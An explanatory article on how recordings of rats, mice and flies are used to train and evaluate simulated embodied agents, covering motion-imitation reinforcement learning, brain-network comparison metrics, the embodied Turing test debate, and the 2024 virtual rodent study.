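# Animal recordings as data for building and testing embodied AI

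## What is recorded from animals and how simulated bodies use it

An embodied agent is an artificial system that senses and acts through a body, which may be a physical robot or a model in a physics simulator. A physics simulator is software that computes how a body moves under forces, contact and gravity. It is hard to make an embodied agent move well, but rats and flies do so routinely, and neuroscientists now record how they do it in great detail. Cameras track the limbs, electrodes and light microscopes record the activity of neurons, and electron microscopes map the wiring between neurons after the animal has died. Researchers have begun to use these recordings to train and test artificial agents, and to set the wiring of the networks that control them.

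How much an agent can get from an animal depends on what the recordings contain. Every method misses something.

### What cameras, electrodes and microscopes capture

Pose tracking estimates the positions of an animal's body parts from video. Several cameras film the animal from different sides, and a neural network marks the same points (a paw, an elbow, the snout) in each image. Because the researchers know where each camera stands, they can combine the marks into three-dimensional positions. *BEAST3D* (2026) uses recordings from a typical set-up, in which six cameras film one rat at 120 frames a second in a circular arena. That rat wears physical markers, but newer systems don't need them. Datasets have become very large. For *Mapping the landscape of social behavior* (2025), Klibaite, Li and colleagues collected over 110 million three-dimensional poses from interacting rats and mice.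 Tracking interacting animals is harder than tracking one, because they hide each other's limbs and the software has to work out which paw belongs to which animal.

Video captures movement but not the forces behind it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-MJX*, describe joint torques (the turning forces at the joints) and muscle activity as prohibitively difficult to measure directly in freely behaving animals. Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), in *The embodied brain*, write that measuring muscles can disturb natural behaviour, which limits how many can be recorded at once. Muscle activity also can't be determined from movement alone, because different combinations of muscle forces can produce the same movement. If an elbow needs 2 units of net torque to bend, the biceps can supply 2 while the triceps rests, or 5 while the triceps supplies 3 in the opposite direction. This redundancy,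 known as Bernstein's degrees-of-freedom problem, arises whenever researchers try to infer an animal's motor commands from its movements.

Electrodes record spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire, with millisecond timing. The usual tool in mice is the Neuropixels probe, a thin silicon needle with recording sites along its length. For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, twelve laboratories inserted 699 of these probes into 139 mice. Their software separated the signals into 621,733 units, but many mixed several neurons together, and strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated ones, about 108 per probe. That total pools all the mice, and most sessions used only two probes, so the count for a single animal is far smaller. For *A critical initialization for biological neural networks*, researchers reprocessed recordings from three mice with eight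 probes each and found between 1,756 and 2,962 neurons per mouse. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that a million neurons are about 1% of a mouse brain, so the best of those three recordings captured roughly one neuron in thirty thousand.

Calcium imaging can record from many more neurons. When a neuron fires, calcium flows into it, and researchers can breed mice whose neurons make a protein that glows as the calcium rises, which a microscope then films. Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMouse*, compiled such recordings from over 2.3 million neurons in the visual cortex of 73 mice, across 323 sessions. Their microscopes took only 6 to 14 frames a second, so each frame covers 70 to 170 milliseconds, and a quick burst of spikes blurs into a single brightening. The method also works poorly deep in the brain, as *Neuropixels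 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* points out. The mice also ran on a wheel with their heads clamped in place, which is a serious drawback for studying how a brain steers a whole body. Zanichelli and colleagues list the shortage of large recordings from freely behaving animals among the field's main gaps.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses (the contact points) between them. Researchers slice or mill the preserved tissue, image it with an electron microscope, trace the neurons with software and correct the errors by hand. Until the fruit fly, complete connectomes existed only for worms, sea squirts and comb jellies, with between a thousand and ten thousand synapses each, according to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit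 fly brain* describes a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord with over 125 million synaptic connections. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, the scientific paper on the same map, reports 166,691 neurons and 44 person-years of hand correction. About 82% of the synapses detected automatically were real, and the detection found about 81% of all real synapses.

The map doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that electron microscopy captures little about the molecules that set a synapse's strength or a neuron's excitability. Modellers often assume that the number of synapses between two neurons indicates how strongly they are connected. Having both the activity and the wiring of the same animal would help, but such datasets are very rare. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes the best-known one.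 Researchers imaged the activity of an estimated 75,909 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then mapped the block of tissue that held them, which measures about one cubic millimetre.

### A body inside a simulator

A body model is a set of rigid pieces that joints hold together. Each independent way in which the body can move is a degree of freedom: an elbow that only bends has one, and a shoulder has three. The rat that Zhang and colleagues use takes 74 numbers to describe at any instant. Three give its position in the arena, four give its orientation and 67 give its joint angles. (The four-number notation for orientation has one number to spare, so the rat really has 73 independent ways to move.)

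Actuators make the body move. The rat has 38, all simple motors that apply torque. It has fewer motors than joint angles, so no controller can set every joint independently. Actuators can also imitate muscles. The same framework includes a mouse forelimb with nine muscles driving four degrees of freedom, so it has the same kind of redundancy as the biceps example. Muscles take a lot of work to model because it is hard to measure where each one attaches and how much force it can produce. This is why the rat, fly and stick insect in the framework use motors.

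The simulated rat's sensors measure its speed, acceleration and rotation, along with force and touch at the paws and skull. Its controller also receives the joint angles and how fast they are changing, which is roughly equivalent to an animal's sense of where its limbs are.

Most researchers in this area simulate bodies in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), which Google DeepMind bought and made freely available in 2021, according to MuJoCo's *Overview*. At each time step, MuJoCo calculates the acceleration of every joint from the positions, velocities and actuator commands, then advances the simulation. In one of Zhang and colleagues' walking tasks, a time step lasts 2 milliseconds and the controller issues a new command every 10 milliseconds.

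For example, suppose a joint is at an angle of 0.500 radians (a radian is about 57 degrees) and turning at 1.0 radian per second, and a motor accelerates it by 50 radians per second squared. After one 2-millisecond step, its speed is 1.1 radians per second and its angle is 0.5022 radians. After five steps under the same command, its speed is 1.5 radians per second and its angle is 0.513 radians.

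Some of the simulation's simplifications affect behaviour. To save computing time, Zhang and colleagues let only the rat's paws and skull make contact, and they can touch only the ground. A real rat presses its paws against its face when it grooms, but the simulated rat's paws meet no resistance there.

Sensors, controller and actuators form a closed loop. The controller reads the sensors and sends a command, and the body moves, which changes the sensor readings and so the next command. Wang-Chen and Ramdya describe two such loops, one between the nervous system and the body and another between the body and its surroundings. The loop is slow in animals. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, attribute the delay to long nerve pathways and slow muscles, and argue that the brain must compensate by predicting. Delays in simulation can be much shorter. According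 to MuJoCo's *Simulation* manual, a controller that reads the simulator's results at the simplest point in the simulation loop gets values that are one time step old, which here means 2 milliseconds, and a small change to the code removes that delay. Modellers who want realistic delays therefore have to add them.

### Learning to copy a recorded movement

Joint angles have to be estimated from the tracked points, because a camera records the skin over the knee while the simulated joint turns somewhere underneath. Zhang and colleagues alternate between fitting the distance from each tracked point to the skeleton, which stays constant, and fitting the joint angles, which change from frame to frame. For their rat, the fitted body is still a median of about 5 millimetres from the tracked points, an error that exists before any controller is trained.

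MuJoCo can compute the forces that would produce a given motion of a given body, a calculation called inverse dynamics. But forces depend on acceleration, and calculating acceleration from tracked positions magnifies tracking errors. At 50 frames a second, a 1-millimetre error in a single frame produces a false acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration due to gravity. Replaying the computed forces without feedback doesn't work well either, because small differences in a simulated body's motion tend to grow quickly from step to step. The body needs a controller that detects this drift and corrects it.

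Reinforcement learning is one way to get such a controller. The controller (or policy) is a network that turns sensory input into commands, and training adjusts it by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. In motion imitation, the reward measures how close the body is to a recorded movement. For a single joint, a simple version looks like this:

reward = exp( −(angle − recorded angle)² / (2σ²) ) − c × command²

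The first part is 1 when the joint matches the recording exactly and falls towards 0 as the two diverge, and σ sets how quickly it falls. The second part lowers the score for effort. Suppose that the real animal's joint in the earlier example was at 0.550 radians 10 milliseconds later, that σ is 0.05 and c is 0.2, and that a full command of 1.0 accelerates the joint by 500 radians per second squared. Three possible commands then score as follows.

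| Command | Angle after 10 ms | Distance from recording | Closeness | Effort charge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.513 | 0.037 | 0.76 | 0.002 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.522 | 0.028 | 0.85 | 0.032 | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 0.540 | 0.010 | 0.98 | 0.200 | 0.78 |

An untrained controller tries commands more or less at random. A second network estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. If that estimate is 0.79, the middle command's reward was 0.03 higher, so training changes the controller slightly to make that command more likely next time. The weak command's reward was lower than the estimate, so that command becomes less likely. One graphics processor can run this process for thousands of copies of the body in parallel.

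Training increases the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting slightly less, and not just the reward for the next 10 milliseconds. This matters for the strongest command, which leaves the joint turning at 6 radians per second. If the animal's joint was about to stop, the simulated joint would overshoot it and lose reward on the following steps.

The full reward in Zhang and colleagues' framework adds up several terms of this kind, for the body's position, heading, joint angles and paw positions, and subtracts penalties for effort and jerky commands. The controller also receives the next five frames of the recording, which specify where the body should go. It then works as an inverse dynamics model, which computes the forces needed to move the body from its present state to a desired one. Zhang and colleagues trained the rat controller on only 842 five-second clips, about 70 minutes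 of movement.

The best command depends on the penalty terms as well as the recording. If c in the example drops from 0.2 to 0.05, the strongest command earns the highest reward, 0.93, even though the recording is the same. Zhang and colleagues say that their controllers find solutions that fit the movement but do not necessarily reproduce the animal's own motor commands. They would need recordings of muscle activity or of the forces between feet and ground to narrow the solutions further. A close match in movement is therefore weak evidence that the forces are right.

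### Comparing a network with a brain

If researchers recorded an animal's neurons while it moved, they can check whether activity inside the artificial network resembles the recorded activity. They most often use an encoding model, a regression that predicts the recorded activity from the network's internal activity or from measured behaviour such as joint angles. They fit a set of weights for each neuron on one part of the data, then test how well those weights predict the neuron's activity in the rest.

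The usual score is explained variance, or R². If a neuron fires 2, 4, 6 and 8 spikes during four movements and the encoding model predicts 4, 4, 6 and 6, the errors are 2, 0, 0 and 2, and their squares add up to 8. Guessing the neuron's average of 5 every time would give squared errors that add up to 20. R² is therefore 1 − 8/20, or 0.6. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average, and a negative score means worse than that.

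Whether a score of 0.6 is good depends on how noisy the neuron is. A neuron fires differently when an animal sees the same picture twice, and a model given only the picture cannot predict that difference. If this noise makes up a fifth of the variance, the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, is about 0.8. A model that scores 0.6 then explains about three quarters of the variance that any model could explain.

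Estimating the ceiling requires recording responses to the same stimulus several times. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) uses recordings from two macaques that saw each of 100 test images 30 times. Averaging over 30 showings reduces the noise variance thirtyfold, which would raise the ceiling in the example above from 0.8 to about 0.99. A ceiling therefore depends on how the researchers processed the recording as well as on the neuron. Images are easy to repeat, but a freely running rat never makes quite the same movement twice, so its ceiling is much harder to estimate.

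Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by which conditions are alike or different in each, without fitting a regression. Suppose a rat walks, runs and grooms. In its motor cortex, the activity patterns for walking and running differ by 1 unit, those for walking and grooming by 5, and those for running and grooming by 6. In the artificial network, the same three differences are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. Walking and running are the most alike in both systems, but the pair furthest apart is not the same. A rank correlation between the two lists gives 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order. The method doesn't require matching individual neurons to individual units, so it can compare systems that differ completely in size and design. Either kind of score can make a model look better than it is, for instance when any system that moves the same body would score as well.

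### Three uses of animal data

Animal recordings can be a training target, meaning that a network is trained to reproduce them. In motion imitation the target is movement, but it can also be neural activity. Willeke and colleagues trained networks to predict the activity of the neurons they had imaged, and found that more data kept improving the predictions, while making the networks larger soon stopped helping. A model fitted in this way to a particular animal, brain area or body is often called a digital twin.

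Recordings can also be an evaluation target, which researchers compare the network with after training it on something else. A resemblance to the animal is more interesting when the network was not trained to have it. Researchers can look for behavioural fidelity, which is how closely the model moves or acts like the animal, or for biological fidelity, which is how far its parts correspond to the animal's parts and work as they do. One dataset can serve as both a training and an evaluation target, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe neural recordings as useful for both fitting models and checking them. But the data used for checking must be kept out of the fitting, or a good score may only show that the network memorised them.

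Finally, animal data can constrain a network's structure before training starts, which is the main use of connectomes. The male fly's 166,691 neurons could in principle form almost 28 billion one-way connections, but its connectome has about 125 million, so a network that copies its wiring starts with more than 99.5% of the possible connections ruled out. The strengths of the remaining connections are still unknown, so modellers have to guess them or set them by training. Wang-Chen and Ramdya warn against training them only to make the simulation work better. In their view, modellers may freely tune technical settings such as a simulator's time step, but neural connections, muscle properties and joint stiffness represent real quantities in an animal. If a fly network's synapses are adjusted until the simulated fly walks, the network has a fly's wiring diagram, but its synaptic strengths come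 from the training.

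## The embodied Turing test and the dispute over whether AI needs animal data

Recording animals in this much detail is expensive. Neuroscientists do it to understand animals, but some researchers argue that it will also lead to better AI. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Communications* in 2023) makes that case. Its 27 authors include many neuroscientists, as well as the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The paper uses the name NeuroAI for research that joins neuroscience and AI. It proposes that the main goal of NeuroAI should be to build an artificial animal that can pass what it calls the embodied Turing test.

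### What the artificial animal has to do

In the game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses with a person and with a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Zador and colleagues swap the person for an animal and the conversation for behaviour. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living one. Each species therefore sets its own test: an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. (Other researchers want to compare internal activity as well, but this test covers only behaviour.)

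Zador and colleagues chose animals for the embodied Turing test because AI in 2022 could beat anyone at chess, but no machine could walk to a shelf, take down the chess set and put out the pieces. The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued that abstract thought is a recent trick that works only because much older skills of perception and movement support it. Zador and colleagues infer that most of the work of building general AI lies in matching those older skills, and that the step from there to human-level intelligence would be considerably smaller.

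AI has not developed in that order. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as having human or superhuman performance on diverse language tasks. They achieved this without a body, so a lot of abstract ability doesn't depend on animal-like movement. The weaker claim, that machines that must act in the physical world could learn something from animals, is still open.

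Zador and colleagues stress three abilities that nearly all animals share. One is purposeful movement, and they think neuroscience can suggest how to organise a controller for it. For example, the lower levels of an animal's motor system can carry on semi-autonomously when the higher levels send no instructions. Animals also control some movements through slow planning at first and later through a fast, reflex-like system.

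Another is flexibility. A network that has mastered the video game *Breakout* can fail badly after a slight change to the rules or to a few pixels. Animals cope with new situations much better, which Zador and colleagues attribute to evolution: it equips them with most of their skills at birth and lets them learn the rest from little experience.

The last is energy efficiency. Training the language model GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts and would need roughly 5,700 years to use that much energy. The comparison favors the brain because it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain and the millions of people one trained model can serve. Efficiency is also an odd item on the list, because an artificial beaver that builds a convincing dam passes the test no matter how much electricity its controller uses.

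### Worms first, primates last

The proposal breaks the test into a series of increasingly difficult ones that follow evolution, using the species that neuroscientists already study: worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates. The series starts with moving towards food and away from threats, which almost all animals can do. Later stages add combining sight with smell, finding the way back to a place, weighing rewards against dangers, and handling objects precisely.

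In this plan, researchers would use animal recordings both to define what each species' test requires and to guide the design of the controllers that try to pass it, so they would have to set some recordings aside for the test.

Zador and colleagues also suggest that once an AI system faithfully reproduces one species, adapting it to others, even humans, may be straightforward, because animals share many core skills and evolve new ones quickly. This is evidence about evolution, which acted on billions of animals over millions of years, and it is unknown whether an engineer can turn an artificial fly into an artificial mouse.

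Zador and colleagues want funding to train researchers who are equally at home in neuroscience and engineering, to build a large shared computing platform, and to do more basic research on how brains compute. They compare the platform to a particle accelerator, and want it because in 2022 training one network on one embodied task could take days on specialised hardware. That need has probably shrunk, because a single graphics processor can now simulate thousands of bodies at once. As a model for funding the basic research, they point to MICrONS, the US intelligence research agency's project behind the cubic-millimetre map of mouse visual cortex. The project aimed specifically to inspire new AI algorithms.

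Even complete success on the embodied Turing test would not settle whether AI needs animal data. The test measures how closely an agent's behaviour matches an animal's, which may not matter to an engineer who wants a useful robot. A perfect artificial rat would freeze at a loud noise and get lost where a rat gets lost. An agent would fail if it navigated better than any rat, because a judge could tell the difference.

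### Newer arguments for bodies and movement

Several later papers try to say more exactly what animals could contribute. They share some authors with the 2022 proposal, which had 27, so they are not independent support for it. Konrad Körding, for instance, co-wrote both the proposal and *Grounding Intelligence in Movement* (Segado, Parodi and colleagues, 2025).

Segado and colleagues want machine-learning researchers to treat movement as a type of data in its own right, like language and images. Movement is compact (the simulated rat's posture takes 74 numbers to describe, while a video frame holds hundreds of thousands of pixels), and physics limits what it can look like. The rough geometry of the skeleton has also stayed the same for hundreds of millions of years, so one model could in principle learn from many species. They would pool existing movement data in a common format, train one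 general model on it, and test that model on practical problems such as diagnosing movement disorders. Some of the tests they suggest, such as whether a model can recover from a physical disturbance, would also suit embodied agents.

They argue that scale alone won't give video models physical realism, and that models built for one species or one kind of sensor won't merge into a general one unless someone designs them to. In their experiments, which they call informal, video generators showed necks turning 180 degrees and failed at simple high-fives. They ran these experiments in 2025 or earlier, so newer generators may not make the same mistakes. They also admit that earlier attempts at generalist models often did no better than specialised ones, but they expect a movement model to be different because all of its tasks depend on the same thing. That prediction is plausible but unproven.

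Most of the data they list come from people. One dataset has over 2,500 hours of wrist-sensor recordings. Video models can distinguish at least 700 human actions, while a leading animal dataset covers 12 behaviours, though across 173 groups of mammals. Anyone building a humanoid robot would surely start with the human data. So a case for animal data has to show that animals offer something extra, such as four-legged movement or recordings from inside the brain that researchers can rarely get from people.

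Fellous and colleagues, who report on a workshop held in August 2025, focus more on the body than on movement data. They hypothesise that a body is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence. Their main support is that the only agents that everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. This is weak support, because those agents are also all made of living cells, and hardly anyone thinks that AI needs cells. By contrast, Ma (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, defines intelligence by motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience, and argues that an agent in a purely digital environment could have all four if it has grounding, which means, roughly, that its concepts connect to something it deals with.

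Even if Fellous and colleagues are right, it doesn't follow that AI needs animal *data*, since a robot could learn from its own trial and error. Some arguments for embodiment even count against using recordings. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) contrasts today's systems with animals, which build their understanding by acting. It lists autonomous experience, as opposed to passive learning from supplied data, among the features that embodied AI lacks. By that distinction, an agent that learns to copy a rat from video is learning from supplied data.

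Fellous and colleagues do give recordings a clear role elsewhere. They propose embodied models that work as "dynamic databases", combining data on wiring, neural activity and behaviour in one simulated animal. The model's adjustable settings would correspond to experiments that could be done on the real animal, so researchers could predict an experiment's result before running it. Such a model would be valuable to neuroscientists even if it never led to better robots.

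### The safety argument is about humans

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, give a different reason for copying brains. Humans are the only agents known to have general intelligence, and they usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. If these abilities come from how the brain is structured and how it learns, researchers might be able to transfer them to machines.

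One of their proposals is the embodied digital twin, a model trained on recordings of brain activity and behaviour to predict each moment from the ones before, then put in a simulated body in a virtual world. They recommend copying selected properties of human brains, such as robust perception and the capacity for cooperation, because humans also wage war and favour their own groups. A copy could also behave in ways nobody intended if it gets some physical detail wrong or receives different inputs.

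Only part of this argument applies to rats and flies. Mineault and colleagues say that mammals, birds and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) also handle unfamiliar situations well, so researchers could learn something about robustness from a digital twin of an animal. But in their account, humans evolved the additional capacities for cooperation and complex social life that matter most for safety. Building a digital rat would let researchers practice the method, but the rat would lack the human traits that make the method attractive for safety.

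### The case that scale is enough

When the 2022 proposal appeared, researchers argued on Twitter about how much AI had taken from neuroscience and how much it should take in future, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* recounts. Sceptics could already point to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that, over 70 years of AI research, researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helped at first, but then progress stalled and a simpler method that used far more computing power overtook it.

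Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course about 20 years later, helped by programs that learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that only search and learning seem to improve without limit as computing gets cheaper, and that designers should build in only methods for discovering things.

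Patel (2023), in *Neuroscience → AI*, applies the lesson to neuroscience and is blunter. Ankit Patel worked on MICrONS, the project that Zador and colleagues hold up as a model, and he asks why it didn't have a bigger impact on AI. He answers that building intelligence doesn't seem to require understanding it deeply, and mostly needs more data and computing power. He doesn't object to using ideas from neuroscience, because engineers can test them cheaply on a computer, but he does object to spending millions on animal experiments in the name of AI. He wants funders to be far more sceptical of claims that such experiments will help AI. He doesn't say they never can, and he makes an exception for large models of the responses of whole brain areas, which he thinks could help.

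The distinction between ideas and data weakens Zador and colleagues' historical argument. They credit neuroscience with convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across an image, because David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of cats inspired the design. Even Sutton, in "The Bitter Lesson," lists convolution among the few built-in features that modern vision systems keep. But engineers borrowed a principle from this work and did not train their networks on recordings from cats, and decades passed between the discovery and its wide use. The example is good evidence for reading neuroscience papers, but weak evidence for the value of a dataset of a hundred million rat poses.

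More recent evidence also suggests that the ideas AI took from neuroscience are old. Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra analysed citations between the two fields for The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He found a real and growing but narrow connection, in which much of what passes from neuroscience to AI consists of classical concepts. He writes that recent achievements in AI owe neuroscience "surprisingly little" in how they actually work. Citations are a crude measure of influence, though. Engineers who use a convolutional network rarely cite the cat studies that inspired its design, and a commentary on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page argues that citation graphs may underestimate the influence. They could also overestimate it when an author mentions the brain without using ideas from neuroscience.

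David Sussillo, who co-wrote the 2022 proposal with 26 others, doesn't fit either camp. He spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, and a person can accept that scale produced today's AI and still doubt that it will be enough. The summary of his interview in The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), is that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still hold secrets for AI in the long term. Metacast's description of *Meta NeuroScientist SHOCKED Me*, a podcast episode in which he discusses the bitter lesson, includes the idea that studying the brain may be the only way out of AI's current limitations.

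Sceptics often say that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. Zador and colleagues reply that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that aircraft designers aren't trying to match what birds can do. They add that engineers who wanted a machine that could fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would be wise to watch birds closely. On their argument, the value of animal data depends on how animal-like the task is.

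The value of animal data also depends on what other training data or practice is available. In all of Sutton's examples, the winning method could get plenty of one or the other. A Go program, for instance, can play itself millions of times. A simulated body can practise almost as easily, so his lesson ought to apply there too. A physical robot learns in real time and can break when it falls, which leaves more room for recordings to help. But engineers have already got legged robots across difficult terrain by training their controllers in simulation, so simulation is a strong alternative to animal data even for physical robots.

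Recordings may be more useful where the goal is hard to write down. Segado and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning needs a well-defined reward, and "groom your face like a rat" is much harder to express as a formula than "get to the top of the stairs". Sutton objects to building in what people believe about a problem, but a rat's recorded movements are data to learn from, so motion imitation is closer to his position than it first appears. A network with a fly's wiring is harder to reconcile with that position, since it starts with a structure it didn't discover for itself.

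### The same agent with and without animal data

Zador and colleagues promise more flexible and efficient AI, while Patel asks whether the return justifies the cost. An experiment could check both points by building the same agent with and without animal data, then comparing the two versions' capability, robustness and training cost.

A fair comparison of agents trained with and without animal data requires the same body, network size, amount of training and tuning effort for both. Researchers should train each version several times, because reinforcement learning can give quite different results from different random starting points. They should score the agents on something other than resemblance to the animal, since that measure would favor the agent trained on animal data by definition. The agent without animal data should have the best alternative, such as a carefully designed reward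 or human movement data, because beating an agent that had no help shows very little about whether animal data are needed.

Suppose that researchers train a simulated four-legged agent to cross rough ground, and count the share of courses that it finishes. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Simulated training steps | Without animal data | With animal data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10% | 45% |
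| 1 billion | 55% | 75% |
| 10 billion | 80% | 81% |

A team that stopped after 100 million steps would report a huge benefit. By 10 billion steps the benefit has almost disappeared, and the remaining difference of one percentage point could easily be chance. This fits Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. A comparison at a single scale therefore can't settle the argument. A gap that stayed wide as training grew would seriously challenge the sceptics' position.

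The animal data in this example still made training cheaper. With them the agent reached 75% after a billion steps, and without them it needed several billion more. If a billion steps cost 100 dollars, the saving is less than 900 dollars, which is less than the price of the cameras. Recording the animals might still be worthwhile if hundreds of teams reused the data, or if the agent practiced on physical robots, where every fall costs money. A 2024 podcast episode from The Transmitter features Zador on how development and evolution might inspire AI that learns from less data, which would also reduce training costs.

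Robustness needs separate trials under conditions that neither agent met in training, such as a slippery floor, a heavier load, a weakened motor or a shove from the side. Two agents that both finish 80% of ordinary courses might finish 60% and 30% on ice. If the agent trained on animal data did better, that would be a stronger argument for using such data than any saving in training time, because Zador and colleagues most admire animals' flexibility in new situations.

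Beating the plain agent also doesn't show that the animal mattered. Recorded movement is smooth and physically possible, and perhaps any smooth movement would have helped as much. Researchers can check by giving a third agent movements from a different species, or by comparing a network that has a fly's wiring with one that has the same number of connections placed at random. If the third agent does just as well, the benefit is real but didn't come from the expensive recordings.

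The safety argument requires a different measure of success. Mineault and colleagues prefer methods that make AI safer without making it much more capable, so they would give little weight to brain data that only improved a system's performance. They would want the system to make fewer dangerous mistakes in unfamiliar situations than it does without the brain data.

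## A simulated rat that imitates real rats

In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) at Harvard University and Google DeepMind trained a simulated rat to copy the movements of real rats, then compared activity in its neural network with activity in the real rats' brains. The same animals therefore provided both the training data (their movement) and the evaluation data (their neural activity). The researchers concluded that two motor areas of the rat brain appear to help compute the forces that a movement needs. The simulated rat imitates real rats well, but the conclusion about the brain is much less certain.

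### The forerunner, which had no movement to copy

The simulated body predates the work on imitating real rats. Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, measured laboratory rats and built a MuJoCo body with 38 controllable degrees of freedom. Simulated tendons bend several joints of the spine, neck and tail together, which is one reason the body has fewer controls than joints. The body also has a 64-by-64-pixel camera on its head.

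This rat learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with rewards for completing tasks and none for moving like a rat. It had to run along a corridor with gaps in the floor, collect orbs in a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl, and touch a ball twice with a forepaw, 800 milliseconds apart. One network learned all four tasks, with only its sensory input to indicate which one it was facing.

The network developed rearing, jumping, running, climbing and spinning. When the simulated rat galloped, its stride frequency matched that of real rats, but its exact movements did not. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026), which builds on this line of work, describes the movements as often unnatural. This rat has almost the same body as the 2024 rat, so it is roughly the "agent without animal data" that a fair test of animal data needs. But the two rats differed in their tasks and training,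 so comparing them is not a controlled test.

Merel and colleagues had no neural recordings to compare with the network, so they studied the network as if it were a brain. Its activity followed posture and behaviour more closely than it followed forces, even in the layers nearest the output. When they switched off 64 units in the final layer, a spinning jump was disrupted. Switching off units further from the output left the jump mostly intact, though it sometimes missed its target. Researchers can easily do such experiments on a simulated rat, and can learn what a part of the network does by changing it and observing the result.

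### 607 hours of rats in an arena

For the 2024 study, Aldarondo and colleagues put one rat at a time into a circular arena a metre across and left it alone for two or three hours a day, over 28 to 63 days. They hung a few Cheerios on strings around the arena to get the rats to rear up. Six cameras filmed at 50 frames a second while 32 tetrodes recorded from the brain. A tetrode is a bundle of four fine wires. A neuron's spikes look slightly different on each wire, so software can separate neurons that lie close together.

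Three rats had electrodes in the motor cortex, a region on the brain's surface that takes part in controlling movement, and contributed 253.5 hours. Another three had them in the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region that also helps control movement, and contributed 353.5 hours. (A seventh rat, with electrodes in the motor cortex, yielded no usable neurons.)

A neural network called DANNCE then located 23 points on the rat's body in three dimensions. The researchers trained it further on 973 hand-labelled frames and tested it on 50 frames from a session not used in training. Its estimates differed from the human labels about as much as one person's labels differed from those they made a month later, so better software could not have done much better on that test.

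Next, the researchers fitted the skeleton to the points by alternately adjusting marker offsets and joint angles, as Zhang and colleagues do. The pose has 74 degrees of freedom, and 38 motors drive the body. For the fitting, the researchers matched the skeleton to each rat's size by eye, but the controller always drove one standard body, so the same simulated animal reproduces the movements of large and small rats.

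### Learning from 71 minutes of movement

The training used about 71 minutes of the 607 hours of recordings, or less than 0.2%. An automatic procedure sorted the recordings into types of behaviour, and the researchers picked 847 five-second clips that covered the range. (The methods section gives 842 clips, or about 70 minutes.)

When the clips contained too much resting, training tended to get stuck on a controller that kept still, which is an easy way to match an animal that isn't moving. The researchers therefore favoured clips with movement. They also threw out clips in which tracking errors had put the skeleton into impossible poses.

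The network they trained is an inverse dynamics model. A Harvard Gazette (2024) article illustrates the idea with a person reaching for a cup of coffee, whose brain works out the path that the arm should follow and turns it into motor commands. In the simulated rat, the path comes from the recording. Fifty times a second, the following steps happen:

1. An encoder receives the body's current state and the real rat's next few frames of movement. This preview lasts between 20 and 200 milliseconds in different versions of the network, and 100 in most.
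2. The encoder compresses all this into 60 numbers, with some random noise added.
3. A decoder combines the 60 numbers with the body's joint angles, speeds and simulated touch and force sensors.
4. The decoder outputs a command for each of the 38 motors, in most analyses a torque. MuJoCo moves the body, and the loop starts again.

The reward has four terms for resemblance and one small penalty for effort. The term for the body's overall position is exp(−100 d²), where d is the horizontal distance in metres between the simulated and real rats' centres of mass. A simulated rat that is 5 centimetres off scores 0.78 on this term, and one that is 10 centimetres off scores 0.37. The term for the paws and other extremities uses 400 instead of 100, so it falls to 0.37 at 5 centimetres. The other two terms compare joint speeds and the body's orientation. Each reward counts 5% less for every step of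 delay, so a reward one second away counts for less than a tenth of an immediate one. The controller therefore learns to move well over the next fraction of a second, but not to plan further ahead. Aldarondo and colleagues consider their models suited to the short-term dynamics of movement and not to how a rat organises its behaviour over longer periods.

Training took two to three days with 4,000 simulated rats in parallel. The researchers then cut all 607 hours into 50-second pieces and had the network imitate every piece.

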